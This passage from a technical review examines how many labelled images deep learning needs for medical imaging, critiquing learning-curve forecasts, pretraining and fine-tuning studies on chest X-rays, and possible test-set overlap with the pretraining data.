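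The power law is an observed pattern, and it may not hold for every task. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derives learning curves from a very simple mathematical model and finds that many, but not all, kinds of data lead to power laws. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) uses a smooth formula that covers the range from random guessing down to the error floor, and presents it as a good approximation rather than the true relationship. Most of the evidence also comes from large datasets, so applying the power law to a few hundred medical images is an extrapolation. Hestness and colleagues, for example, trained translation networks on up to 4.5 million sentences.

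### A forecast from 200 images per class

The best-known attempt to apply it to medical images is *How much data is needed to train a medical image deep learning system* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2015). The task was to identify which of six body regions a CT slice shows (brain, neck, shoulder, chest, abdomen or pelvis). Cho and colleagues trained GoogLeNet, a network with 22 convolutional layers, and mention no pretraining. They used training sets of six sizes, repeated each experiment ten times, and set aside a quarter of each training set for validation. They tested every network on 1,000 new images of each region. Later they trained with 1,000 images per class as a check.

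| Training images per class | Training images in total | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 8.0% |
| 10 | 60 | 17.4% |
| 20 | 120 | 51.5% |
| 50 | 300 | 77.2% |
| 100 | 600 | 89.7% |
| 200 | 1,200 | 95.7% |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 97.25% |

The first accuracy figure is below the 17% expected from guessing among six regions, probably because Cho and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right region a score above 95%.

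With 600 images in total, the network was correct about 90% of the time by this strict standard, but accuracy varied widely between body regions. With 50 images per class, it recognised 99% of the necks but only 56% of the pelvises. Even with 200 per class, it missed more than a tenth of the pelvises. Cho and colleagues don't report how many patients the slices came from.

They then fitted a power law to the results from the six smaller training sets, assuming that accuracy would eventually reach 100% and giving the results for 100 and 200 images far more weight than the others. The curve predicted about 98% accuracy with 1,000 images per class and 99.5% with 4,092 per class, or about 24,600 images in total.

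Cho and colleagues considered the first prediction a success because the accuracy they observed, 97.25%, was close to it. But forecasting when accuracy will reach 99.5% requires predicting the small error that remains, and the curve did this less well. Refitting it to the published averages with the same weights gives a *b* of about 0.8 and a predicted error of 1.5% at 1,000 images per class. The observed error was 2.75%, nearly twice as high.

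A simple calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows how much this matters. It draws a power law with no floor through the last two observed points:

1. The error was 4.33% with 200 images per class and 2.75% with 1,000.
2. Five times as many images therefore multiplied the error by 0.635, which makes *b* about 0.28.
3. Reaching 99.5% accuracy means cutting the error from 2.75% to 0.5%, a factor of 5.5.
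4. With a *b* of 0.28, that takes about 420 times as many images, or roughly 420,000 per class.

This result is about a hundred times the published forecast. It doesn't justify planning to collect 2.5 million CT slices, because two points can't establish a curve and the result is extremely sensitive to both. If the error at 1,000 images had been 2.5% instead of 2.75%, the same calculation would give about 110,000 images per class.

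A third curve, a power law with an error floor of 2.7%, passes almost exactly through the observed errors at 100, 200 and 1,000 images per class, and it never reaches 99.5% accuracy. Its *b* is about 2.2, far steeper than anything Hestness and colleagues found, so the curve is probably wrong in detail. The *b* of 0.8 in the published forecast is also well outside their range, while 0.28 is inside it. But the data can't rule out a floor, and some of the slices may be ambiguous, which would produce one.

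Reaching 99.5% accuracy might take 4,000 images per class, 400,000 per class, or more than anyone could collect. These forecasts are much less reliable than the measured accuracies.

### Small errors in accuracy, large errors in images

Cho and colleagues' problem is a general one. Learning curves are nearly flat by the time accuracy is high, so a tiny mistake in predicting accuracy causes a large mistake in the number of images needed to reach a target. In a power law with no floor, misjudging the model's error by a factor of *f* means misjudging the number of images by a factor of *f*^(1/*b*). If *b* is 0.28, misjudging the error by 10% changes the estimated number of images by 40%, and misjudging it by a factor of 2 changes the estimate by a factor of about 12.

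Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, tested such forecasts on ImageNet, where they could compare them with actual results. Their network needed 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. They fitted four formulas to its results on up to 600,000 images and extended each curve. The predicted accuracies were off by only 1 to 6 percentage points, but the predicted numbers of images were off by 120,000 to 310,000. When they fitted the formulas to results on only 125,000 images, all four curves were far from the actual results.

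One study found no single best formula for forecasting how many images are needed. Each formula was almost always too optimistic or almost always too pessimistic, and the power law was one of the optimistic ones. The study suggests using several formulas to get rough lower and upper bounds. It also recommends collecting data in up to five rounds and refitting the curves after each, because in its simulations a single forecast often led to far too few or far too many images.

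The team with 600 X-rays can use the same idea on a smaller scale. It can train on 60, 120, 240 and 480 images, compare the results by cross-validation, and see whether the last doubling still helped. If it did, another few hundred X-rays will probably help too. Comparing the networks on the 120 test images would be a mistake, because the team should use those only once and because getting a single X-ray right or wrong changes the accuracy by almost a percentage point. The team also can't predict from a curve that ends at 480 images what would happen with 50,000.

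### Why tasks differ so much

Published studies report success with about a hundred to many thousands of images. The range is partly due to differences in the tasks and in what the researchers counted.

At the small end of the range of training set sizes, *Deep learning recognises antibiotic modes of action from brightfield images* (Krentzel, Kho and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to tell drugs and doses apart in photographs of *E. coli* bacteria exposed to 22 antibiotics at four doses. The network was scored on whether it recognised the drug's mode of action, meaning how the drug attacks the bacteria. *How many radiographs are needed to re-train a deep learning system* (Silva, Hayat and colleagues, 2022) trained a network to draw boxes around the bones in X-rays of racehorses' knees. *A convolutional neural network-based screening tool for X-ray serial crystallography* (Ke, Brewster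 and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to decide whether an X-ray beam had hit a tiny crystal, since a hit leaves a pattern of bright spots on the detector.

Waisman, La Greca and colleagues (2019) trained a network to detect when mouse stem cells start turning into another type of cell (*Deep Learning Neural Networks Highly Predict Very Early Onset of Pluripotent Stem Cell Differentiation*). Soufi, Otake and colleagues (2025) trained one to outline 19 muscles and three bones in CT scans (*Validation of musculoskeletal segmentation model with uncertainty estimation for bone and muscle assessment*).

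| Study | Training data | Result | Pretrained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krentzel and colleagues | 8 to 15 images per drug and dose, 736 to 1,380 in total | Within 5% of the accuracy at which the curve levelled off | Yes, on ImageNet |
| Silva and colleagues | 96 X-rays | Some networks scored above 0.95 on all three measures of detection | Yes, on COCO, a set of everyday photographs |
| Ke and colleagues | 100 images | 91% and 95% correct on two test sets | None described |
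| Waisman and colleagues | More than 400 images | Over 90% correct on independent test images | The main text doesn't say |
| Soufi and colleagues | 10 scans | Dice score of 0.931, rising to 0.947 with 40 scans | None described |

**The strength of the visual signal** probably matters most. The stem cell study varied it by photographing the cells at different times after the change began. With about 800 training images per group, the network classified all the test images correctly at 6 hours and 97% of them at 2 hours. At 0 hours, before anything had changed, it did no better than chance. More training images wouldn't have helped, because the two groups of images didn't differ.

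Krentzel and colleagues saw a similar pattern across doses. Eight images per condition were enough at the dose that halves bacterial growth, but the network needed 15 per condition at a quarter of that dose. In the crystal study, one experiment produced spots that often covered a single pixel. A network trained on 1,000 images from that experiment found only 69% of the hits. Networks trained on the same number of images from each of four other experiments found between 91% and 98.5%.

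A team can sometimes strengthen the signal in its images without collecting more. Ke and colleagues adjusted each image so that bright spots stood out from their immediate surroundings. On images from one type of detector, this raised accuracy from 69% to 91%. Increasing the training set from 100 to 4,000 images raised it by only three more points, to 94%.

**Variation between images** increases the number a network needs, because it has to see enough examples of each variety. The horse X-rays varied little, since they all showed the same joint from the same angle and came from one institution. They also came from only 198 horses, two knees each. Silva and colleagues don't say whether they kept both knees of a horse on the same side of the split, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

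In the crystal study, a hundred training images were enough only for the kinds of image they included. Networks trained on images from one type of detector were right about 92% of the time on new images from that detector, but only 12% of the time on images from an experiment that used another type. When Ke and colleagues added training images from that experiment, accuracy on its images rose to 91%.

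Accuracy also depends on **the number of classes**. In 2021, Brigato and Iocchi trained the same group of networks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100. With 1,000 training images in total, the networks classified 67% of the test images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 23% on CIFAR-100. However, having more classes may reduce the number of images needed per class. Krentzel and colleagues needed only eight images per condition, but they had 89 conditions, and what the network learned about bacteria from one condition probably helped it with the others.

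**Wrong labels** can mislead a network during training, and in the test set they make correct answers look wrong. Krentzel and colleagues found an example when they tested whether their network could identify the mode of action of a drug it had never seen. For three drugs that the literature describes as attacking the same pair of proteins, the network gave the expected answer in 1 of 12 attempts. A laboratory test then showed that two of the three don't specifically attack those proteins. More images of these drugs with the same labels wouldn't have solved the labelling problem. In the crystal study, even the expert who labelled the faintest spots gave uncertain answers when classifying the images again.

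Outlining provides more training labels per image than classifying, because every pixel has a label. A CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels provides one label for classifying and 262,144 for outlining, although neighbouring pixels are far from independent. This helps explain how Soufi and colleagues got a Dice score of 0.931 from only 10 scans. But their network processed the scans slice by slice, and a scan has about 500 slices, so 10 scans are roughly 5,000 images. That is well above the supposed minimum, although the images came from very few patients.

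The average Dice score rose to 0.941 with 20 scans, 0.945 with 30 and 0.947 with 40. The gain from 30 to 40 scans wasn't statistically significant, so the scores had nearly stopped improving, though a test on 50 patients could easily miss a small gain. The extra scans helped mainly by making the results more consistent between patients, as the standard deviation fell from 0.034 with 10 scans to 0.013 with 40.

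The word "enough" also means different things in these studies. Krentzel and colleagues asked when the curve had nearly levelled off, which a network can do at a low accuracy as well as a high one. Waisman and colleagues asked when the network stopped doing much worse on validation images than on training images. They wrote that it was "underfitted" with 1,400 images or fewer, but a gap of that kind is what most researchers call overfitting. Readers could easily take the figure of 1,400 as a minimum. Yet with every training set above 400 images, the network was still right on more than 90% of a separate set of test images. (They also cut each photograph into four, so the 1,400 images came from about 350 photographs.)

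Pretraining on other images explains only part of the contrast. Krentzel and colleagues' network needed 736 to 1,380 images in total with pretraining, and about 1,400 to 1,750 when it started from random weights. Ke and colleagues needed only a hundred images with a small network and no pretraining, because bright spots on a dark background are easy to learn.

### Training from scratch

Without pretraining, a team mainly chooses the network's design and how to treat the images. Brigato and Iocchi (2020) compared three simple networks, each with four convolutional layers, to ResNet-20, a deeper network that was standard for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Without data augmentation, all three simple networks were more accurate than ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 320 images per class, and the largest was ahead by about 10 percentage points. ResNet-20 was the most accurate only with 1,280 images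 per class.

The number of parameters doesn't explain this result, although the result seems to support the argument that large networks fail on small datasets. The largest of the simple networks had 398,000 parameters, more than ResNet-20's 273,000, but ResNet-20 has more layers and does more computation per image. The simple networks also performed about equally well, although the largest had about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest.

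The deeper network caught up with the simple ones sooner on easier tasks, matching them from about 160 images per class on small pictures of clothing and from about 80 on house numbers. So the best network depends on the task as well as the number of images.

Two simple techniques, dropout and data augmentation, improved accuracy. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one feature. It raised accuracy by up to about 10 points on house numbers, but by much less on clothing. Data augmentation improved accuracy by large margins.

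In 2021, Brigato and Iocchi trained several small networks and averaged their predictions. They gave the group the same total computation as each single network they compared it with. With 50 images per class on CIFAR-10, one network of 110 layers was right 44% of the time, a single shallow but wide network reached 55%, and 20 small networks together reached 58%. With 100 images per class, the group reached 67%, about the same as the mid-sized network of 2020 had reached with 1,280 per class and no augmentation.

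Better methods cut the number of images needed by more than 90% in about a year, so any minimum taken from the 2020 curve would already have been out of date. But 67% accuracy on ten classes is still poor for most purposes, and results on everyday photographs are weak evidence of how well a network trained from scratch would do on 480 chest X-rays.

### When a simpler model does as well

A network can improve steadily with more images and still be the wrong tool. In *A model is worth tens of thousands of examples*, Dagès, Cohen and Bruckstein (2023) compared networks with methods that need no training data, using artificial problems whose mathematics they knew exactly.

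In the first problem, the task was to recover a clean signal of 32 numbers from a blurred and noisy copy. The best possible method is a known linear formula, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. It has an average squared error of 1.74. Dagès and colleagues also trained a linear model, which had to learn its weights from examples, and networks with one to three convolutional layers:

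| Training examples | Linear model | Networks with one to three convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.20 | 12.39 to 20.40 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 3.66 to 4.91 |
| 1,000 | 1.81 | 1.92 to 2.17 |
| 10,000 | 1.75 | 1.80 to 1.87 |
| 100,000 | 1.75 | 1.76 to 1.77 |

The linear model did better than the networks at every training-set size, and each extra layer made the results worse. With 100,000 examples, the differences had almost vanished. This is expected when the right answer is linear, because a network can learn it but first has to learn not to use its extra flexibility.

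The second problem was to measure the radius and position of a blurred disk in a picture. AlexNet and two other well-known designs needed about 10,000 pictures or more to match a hand-designed method, whether they started from random or pretrained weights. Dagès and colleagues concluded that a hand-designed method is preferable with fewer than 10,000 training examples.

This is one of the few experiments with a result at the top of the range practitioners quote. But it compared the networks with experts who knew exactly how the pictures had been made. Nobody has a formula for how tuberculosis appears on an X-ray, so a team with 600 X-rays has no such expert to outperform. Its realistic alternative to a deep network is a simpler model that also learns from the 600 images.

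In 2020, Schulz and colleagues compared linear models, slightly more flexible models and deep networks on standard sets of handwritten digits and clothing pictures, and on brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The more flexible models did better on the digits and clothing. On the brain scans, the linear models predicted people's age or sex about as well as the deep networks did, and were still improving as the number of people approached 10,000.

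Abrol and colleagues replied in 2021 that such comparisons often gave the networks measurements that other software had already extracted from the scans. When they trained networks directly on the structural MRI images, the networks did substantially better than the standard methods and gained more from additional data.

The two findings are compatible. If someone has already reduced each scan to a list of measurements, a deep network may have little left to learn, and a linear model needs less computation and is easier to check. If the useful pattern is still in the pixels, a network can learn patterns that a linear model can't, provided it has enough scans. A team with 480 training images can't know in advance which case applies, but it can train a simple model on the same images and see whether the network does better.

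## What pretraining changes

The team with 480 training images can start with a pretrained network instead of random weights and adapt it to chest X-rays, as most researchers with small medical datasets do. This can greatly improve a classifier that would otherwise barely beat guessing, but sometimes it makes almost no difference.

### Three ways to reuse a network

An image network has two parts. The encoder, which is nearly all of the network, turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score. A network pretrained on ImageNet outputs 1,000 scores, one for each category of photograph, and these are no use for X-rays. The team therefore replaces the last layer with one that has random weights and the right number of outputs, then trains the network again on its own images. The team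 has to choose which weights this training may change.

With **frozen features**, the team keeps the whole encoder fixed and trains only the new layer. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has over 23 million parameters, but its encoder outputs 2,048 features per image. A new layer that separates diseased from healthy images needs one weight per feature plus a constant, or 2,049 parameters. For three classes, it needs 6,147.

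In **full fine-tuning**, the pretrained weights are only a starting point, and training can change all of them.

**Gradual unfreezing** is a compromise between training only the last layers of a pretrained network and training all of them from the start. In *Training Deep Learning models with small datasets*, Romero, Interian and colleagues (2019) split a network into three groups of layers. They trained only the last group at first, then added the middle group after 10% of the training steps and the group nearest the image after 20%. They also set the middle group to change a third as fast as the last group, and the group nearest the image a ninth as fast. The reasoning is that the simple patterns in the early layers are useful for any picture, while the later layers need more correction.

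Freezing is popular because full fine-tuning can quickly overfit when labels are very scarce. But Ewen, Diaz-Rodriguez and Ramsay point out in *Structured Output Regularization* (2025) that the frozen parts never adapt to the new kind of image. If none of the 2,048 features responds to a faint sign of tuberculosis, no weighting of them will detect it.

Freezing doesn't rule out overfitting either. A layer with 2,049 weights can usually fit even random labels on 480 images. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot learning for inference in medical imaging with subspace feature representations*, recommend condensing the features first. They ran 14 small medical datasets through a frozen ResNet-18, which gives 512 features per image. The usual method of condensing keeps the combinations of features that vary most between images, but that variation may be unrelated to disease. Discriminant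 analysis instead keeps the combinations that best separate the labelled classes. When they kept only a few combinations, discriminant analysis led to significantly better accuracy than the usual method or using all 512 features.

Frozen ImageNet features can work well even on images that look nothing like ImageNet photos. Kloster, Langenkämper and colleagues (2020) sorted microscope images into ten groups in *Deep learning-based diatom taxonomy on virtual slides*. Nearly all the groups were diatoms, which are algae with patterned glass shells. They trained only a new classifier on top of frozen ImageNet layers, and with 100 to 300 images per class, their F1 scores were around 97%. But that is 1,000 to 3,000 images in total, and the shells have much clearer patterns than most diseases do.

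Pretraining doesn't require labels, although ImageNet has them. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of more than 150 studies, describes several ways to pretrain without them. Developers can hide most of an image and train the network to fill in the missing parts, or train it to give matching outputs for two altered versions of the same image. If the images come with text, they can train it to match each image to its description. Hospitals have large archives of X-rays with written reports, so this last method needs no extra work from radiologists.

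### Fifty to 2,000 chest X-rays

Romero and colleagues ran one of the few pretraining experiments that uses only small datasets. They made four tasks from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Three were to detect a single disease (emphysema, hernia or pneumonia), and the fourth was to label 14 diseases at once. They trained a DenseNet121 network on between 50 and 2,000 images. For comparison, they trained simple models on 79 hand-made features that describe each X-ray's brightness and texture. Logistic regression was the best of these models.

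On emphysema and hernia, logistic regression could beat a network trained from scratch when the training set was very small. A network pretrained on ImageNet beat logistic regression at every size. On pneumonia, both approaches did poorly with fewer than 2,000 images.

The version published in 2020, *Targeted transfer learning to improve performance in small medical physics datasets*, adds that DenseNet121 needed at least 1,600 patients to match logistic regression on the 14-disease task and 10,000 to beat it. These numbers are very close to the rule of thumb, but they apparently describe a network without pretraining. Romero and colleagues write that below 2,000 images, networks did no better than traditional methods until the team added careful training and transfer learning.

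The choice of pretraining images mattered more than any other factor tested. Pretraining on 40,561 X-rays of arms and hands was no better than pretraining on ImageNet, which contains everyday photographs such as those of cats and dogs. Pretraining on large collections of chest X-rays was significantly better than ImageNet on three of the four tasks.

Pretraining on images of the same body part made the most striking difference for emphysema. A network pretrained on about 75,000 chest X-rays labelled for 13 other diseases reached a moderately good AUC of 0.80 with 50 training images. Romero and colleagues report this as an improvement of 14% over pretraining on ImageNet and of more than 30% over no pretraining. If those percentages are relative, the AUC was about 0.70 with ImageNet and at most 0.62 without pretraining, which is slightly better than guessing.

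Pretraining didn't work this well on every task. The gain was only 7% on pneumonia, and on two of the four tasks no method exceeded an AUC of 0.70 with fewer than 2,000 images.

The design has several weaknesses. Romero and colleagues drew one training sample for each size, and a different 50 X-rays might have given a rather different AUC. They chose the training settings using 2,000 images and then applied them to the smaller sets. They used a fixed validation set to decide when to stop training. For emphysema, this set held 151 positive and 151 negative cases, so the network trained on 50 images relied on more than 350 labelled images in total.

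Some of the test sets were small too. The preprint lists 55 positive pneumonia cases for testing and 97 for validation, but the published version reverses these numbers. With 55 positive and 55 negative images, an AUC of 0.70 has a margin of error of roughly 0.10 either way, so the 7% gain on pneumonia means little. The emphysema result is firmer because that test set had 1,093 positive cases, but it also relied on the easiest kind of pretraining, which used images from the same collection as the test set. Romero and colleagues report no overlap between the two sets, but they don't say whether they checked for patients with images in both.

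### Why large datasets hide the benefit

A well-known paper from the same year, *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019), seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. It compared ImageNet weights with random ones on about 250,000 photographs of retinas and 223,000 chest X-rays. ImageNet weights raised ResNet-50's AUC on the retinas from 0.964 to 0.967. On the chest X-rays, the effects were small and mixed, and some diseases were detected slightly less well after pretraining.

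They also trained ResNet-50 on smaller samples of the retinal photographs:

| Training images | AUC from random weights | AUC from ImageNet weights | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.922 | 0.946 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 0.933 | 0.948 | 0.015 |
| 50,000 | 0.953 | 0.957 | 0.004 |
| 100,000 | 0.959 | 0.960 | 0.001 |

The benefit was clear at 5,000 images and almost gone at 100,000. Pretraining also saved many labels on small datasets, since the pretrained network did better with 5,000 images than the network without pretraining did with 10,000, though not as well as the latter did with 50,000. So dataset size explains much of the disagreement with Romero and colleagues, because a network trained on a quarter of a million labelled photographs can learn from them whatever it would have learned from ImageNet.

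Raghu and colleagues nevertheless wrote that their conclusions hold "in the very small data regime", meaning these 5,000 images. They argued that ResNet-50 is too large for the task. On this view, pretraining mostly compensates for the network's excess size. When trained on the 5,000 images, two networks about a third the size of ResNet-50 gained at most 0.003 from pretraining. From random weights they reached 0.936, compared with 0.922 for ResNet-50.

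A small network trained from scratch may be enough to replace pretraining at 5,000 images, but that's doubtful at 200. In *hZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) trained a network with about 250,000 parameters from scratch on 50 images per class. On retinal scans with four classes, or 200 images, its average F1 score was 0.27, when guessing would get about 0.25. The best of 21 modified versions reached only 0.33, so a small network clearly isn't always enough. The network did better on some other tasks, such as tissue slides, where it scored 0.58. It was a transformer, which usually needs more data than a convolutional network, so a small convolutional network might have done better.

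The two groups also disagree about what the pretrained weights contribute. Raghu and colleagues replaced each layer's pretrained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, which erased everything the network had learned about images but kept the weights at a sensible scale. With 10,000 images, pretraining raised the AUC from 0.933 to 0.948, and the network with randomized weights reached 0.944, so the scale alone gave most of the gain.

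Romero and colleagues repeated this with their small training sets and found that the scrambled weights were no better than ordinary random ones, while the real ImageNet weights were significantly better. This fits the idea that a network trained on a few hundred images has to reuse pretrained features, while one trained on thousands can learn its own and mainly needs a good starting point. However, none of these experiments used between 2,000 and 5,000 images, and the two groups used different networks and diseases.

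### Freezing or fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues suggest training from scratch with hundreds of thousands of images, fine-tuning with thousands, and freezing the encoder with hundreds or fewer. The experiments only partly support this. With 50 to 2,000 X-rays, Romero and colleagues found that full fine-tuning and gradual unfreezing did almost equally well. Both beat frozen ImageNet features on emphysema and on the 14-disease task, but made little difference on the other two tasks. The feared overfitting didn't appear, possibly because they stopped training as soon as the validation results got worse.

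Fine-tuning can also fail badly. *VOLMO* (2026) compares fine-tuning every weight of RETFound, a foundation model for retinal images, with keeping its encoder frozen. On hypertensive retinopathy, which is retinal damage from high blood pressure, the fully fine-tuned model classified every image as diseased, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. With a frozen encoder, both were about 64%. But fine-tuning was better for macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina, with an F1 score of 91 against 87.

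Frozen features are probably a safer choice when the encoder's pretraining images resemble the new ones, because the features need less adjustment. Romero and colleagues froze an ImageNet encoder that had not been trained on X-rays. A team can try both freezing and fine-tuning and compare them by cross-validation, since training a single linear layer on frozen features takes only minutes.

### Counting the cases for 21 findings

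*How Many Samples to Label for an Application Given a Foundation Model?* (Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia et al., 2025) examines how many labelled X-rays a frozen encoder needs. The study used MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports, and labels that software extracted from those reports. Each of 21 findings became a yes-or-no task with five normal X-rays for every positive case.

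The experiment compared four encoders. ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet. Rad-DINO learned from chest X-rays without text or labels, and the version used here was trained on 1.4 million images. It has 87 million parameters, according to *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025). XrayCLIP and XraySigLIP learned by matching about a million images to text, using two variants of the same method.

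Nechaev and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of each encoder, using 5 to 1,000 positive cases. They repeated every setting ten times with different random samples, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of the earlier experiment. They fitted a power law to the results with fewer than 50 positive cases and calculated where the curve would reach an AUC of 0.90.

For each encoder, the table gives the AUC it reached with all the available training data and the predicted number of positive cases needed for an AUC of 0.90.

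| Finding | ResNet-50 | Rad-DINO | XrayCLIP | XraySigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary fibrosis (scarred lungs) | 0.85; 2,545 | 0.92; 104 | 0.97; 24 | 0.99; 8 |
| Mass in a lobe of the lung | 0.71; over 1 million | 0.81; 156,000 | 0.86; 7,605 | 0.96; 53 |
| Pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart) | 0.65; over 1 million | 0.73; 98,922 | 0.77; 5,486 | 0.92; 79 |
| Raised part of the diaphragm | 0.78; 1,805 | 0.84; 5,315 | 0.86; 688 | 0.84; 8,954 |
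| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 0.64; over 1 million | 0.58; over 1 million | 0.89; 7,071 | 0.81; 67 |
| Broken collarbone | 0.56; over 1 million | 0.69; over 1 million | 0.74; 172,000 | 0.73; over 1 million |

No single minimum could summarise this table, because the number of cases that seem to be needed depends on both the encoder and the finding. It can range from 53 to over a million for the same finding across encoders, and from 8 to over a million for the same encoder across findings.

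Each case comes with five normal X-rays, so 8 cases means 48 images and 80 cases means 480, the size of the training set in the running example. By these forecasts, 480 images would be enough for XraySigLIP to reach 0.90 on 11 of the 20 findings with a result. For 16 of 21 findings, ResNet-50 was forecast to need over a million cases, or no number of cases would be enough.

The measured AUCs are more trustworthy than the forecasts. Extending a curve from under 50 cases to over a million stretches it by a factor of more than 20,000, so a forecast of "over a million" only indicates that the curve was nearly flat. Nechaev and colleagues also required every fitted curve to level off at an AUC between 0.80 and 1.00. With all its training data, ResNet-50 scored 0.45 on a widened oesophagus, which is worse than guessing, but its fitted curve still had to level off at 0.80 or higher.

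Like the error floor, the assumed plateau has a large effect on the estimated number of cases needed. Suppose an encoder has an AUC of 0.80 with 10 cases and 0.85 with 50. If the curve levels off at 1.00, the AUC reaches 0.90 with about 480 cases. If the curve levels off at 0.92, that takes about 2,100 cases, and if it levels off at 0.90, the AUC never reaches 0.90.

Some of the forecasts conflict with the study's own measurements. XraySigLIP was predicted to need 67 cases of atelectasis to reach an AUC of 0.90, yet it scored only 0.81 with all the training data, and atelectasis is one of the most common findings on hospital X-rays. Nechaev and colleagues conclude that 50 to 100 positive cases are often enough to predict an encoder's final accuracy, because the average error of the predicted AUC falls quickly up to about that number. As with the ImageNet forecasts by Lucas and colleagues,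 a prediction can be close on accuracy but far off on the number of images needed.

Three choices in the design also make the tasks look easier or cheaper than they would be in a hospital:

- The negative X-rays showed a normal organ. Telling fibrosis from healthy lungs is easier than telling it from other lung diseases.
- A validation set with 10% of all the data decided when to stop training, and the case counts leave it out.
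- When a finding had too few normal X-rays, the researchers duplicated some before splitting the data. They don't say whether they kept the copies on the same side of the split.

### Test X-rays in the pretraining data

The best encoders may also have had an unfair advantage from pretraining on MIMIC-CXR. The official split puts 368,960 of the collection's 377,110 images (98%) in the training set (*Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, 2023). Chen, Varma and colleagues included MIMIC-CXR in their data for XrayCLIP and XraySigLIP and followed the official splits (*A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation*, 2024). Rad-DINO's training data very probably contained the same images, since *MAIRA-2* (2024) lists a set of exactly 368,960 images among its sources, and *Vision-language models for chest radiography do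 not always need the image* (2026) gives the same number for the MIMIC-CXR images used to train the original Rad-DINO.

Nechaev and colleagues divided the X-rays for each finding at random instead of using the official split. If they drew on the whole collection, most of their test images were in the pretraining data of all three chest X-ray encoders.

They argue that the comparison is still fair because no encoder learned from the structured labels. This is a reasonable defence for Rad-DINO, which learned from pictures alone. It's much weaker for XrayCLIP and XraySigLIP, because their pretraining matched X-rays to the same reports that the test labels come from. XraySigLIP may have learned to connect a particular test X-ray with the words "pulmonary fibrosis" before the experiment began, an advantage it wouldn't have with a hospital's new X-rays.

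Nobody has measured how much this overlap raised the scores. The two encoders that learned from text were far ahead of Rad-DINO on most findings, as one would expect if the overlap had helped them, but text may simply teach an encoder better features. Chen and colleagues kept one collection, OpenI, out of training. Their full system picked the right disease from four options 71% of the time on OpenI and 57% of the time on MIMIC-CXR test images. The collections differ in difficulty, but a system that had merely memorised its training images wouldn't do this well on a new collection.

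A new hospital would probably need more than the forecast 8 cases, though the pretrained encoder may still need far fewer labels than ResNet-50. Repeating the experiment on X-rays from a hospital outside the pretraining data would show how much of that advantage holds there.

### Retinas, brains and tumours

Other foundation models also show large gains in some cases and none in others. RETFound was pretrained on 1.6 million unlabelled retinal images, according to *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (2025). One might therefore expect it to beat an ImageNet-pretrained network on any retinal task with few labels.

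*Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective* (2025) compared RETFound with ordinary networks pretrained on everyday photographs. The ordinary networks did about as well at detecting cataract and poor vision caused by disease, even with only 100 or 200 training images, half of them positive. RETFound was clearly better at detecting diseases of the rest of the body from the retina, especially with few training images. These diseases leave much fainter traces in the eye than a cataract does, so specialised pretraining may matter most where the signal is weak, although one set of comparisons can't establish that. RETFound still generalised poorly to patients from other ethnic groups.

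In a 2025 competition on brain MRI, teams adapted pretrained models with a few labelled scans and then tested them on scans from another continent. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026) reports that the best of these models beat networks trained only on labelled scans, even when those labelled scans came from the same source as the test scans. Doing well on scans from a new source is stronger evidence of reliability than a good score on familiar data. The paper also reports that ordinary training with labels remains very competitive when labels are plentiful.

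*Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026) describes Prov-GigaPath, a pathology model for tissue slides that had the best accuracy on 25 of 26 tasks. This shows that a good encoder is useful for many tasks, but it doesn't show how few labels would have been enough.

### Has the large dataset only moved elsewhere?

A sceptic could reply that none of this is deep learning with a small dataset. The 50 X-rays in the emphysema experiment were in addition to 75,000 others, and XraySigLIP's 8 cases were in addition to a million images. On this view, the rule of thumb was right, and the researchers satisfied it by using data other people had collected.

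If a pretrained network learns to read chest X-rays from 50 examples, that isn't evidence that a large network could do so from scratch. Anyone who reports such a result should name the pretraining data as well as the 50 images.

But practitioners use the rule to decide how many images a team has to collect and label, so it matters whether the team or someone else supplies the pretraining images. The team with 600 X-rays can download a pretrained encoder for free and only has to label its own images. Methods such as Rad-DINO's need no labels for pretraining. If the rule counted ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, every team with an internet connection would already meet it, and it wouldn't help anyone decide how many images to collect.

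The pretraining dataset doesn't have to be enormous. *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* describes a tumour encoder that was pretrained on 11,467 scan images and outperformed conventionally trained models, especially when there were few labels. *Domain- and task-specific transfer learning for medical segmentation tasks* compares pretraining datasets for networks that outline structures in medical images. Pretraining on a dataset that matched both the image type and the task produced outlines at least as accurate as pretraining on other datasets, including ImageNet, which was ten times larger.

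More pretraining data doesn't reliably help, at least on small tests. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025), an encoder pretrained on 3.5 million images with reports didn't consistently beat Rad-DINO on one small public dataset. It did beat Rad-DINO in the other experiments, so the researchers suspect the dataset was too small to show the difference.

The objection is strongest when there is no suitable collection for pretraining. A team studying a rare type of scan may find only ImageNet, or medical images of the wrong body part, which Romero and colleagues found were no better than ImageNet. It should then expect to need more labels than a team with chest X-rays. A team also needs its own test images, whatever it uses for pretraining. Pretraining may reduce the number of X-rays a team needs for training from thousands to hundreds, but the team still has only 120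 to test the result.

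## How precisely a small test set measures a model

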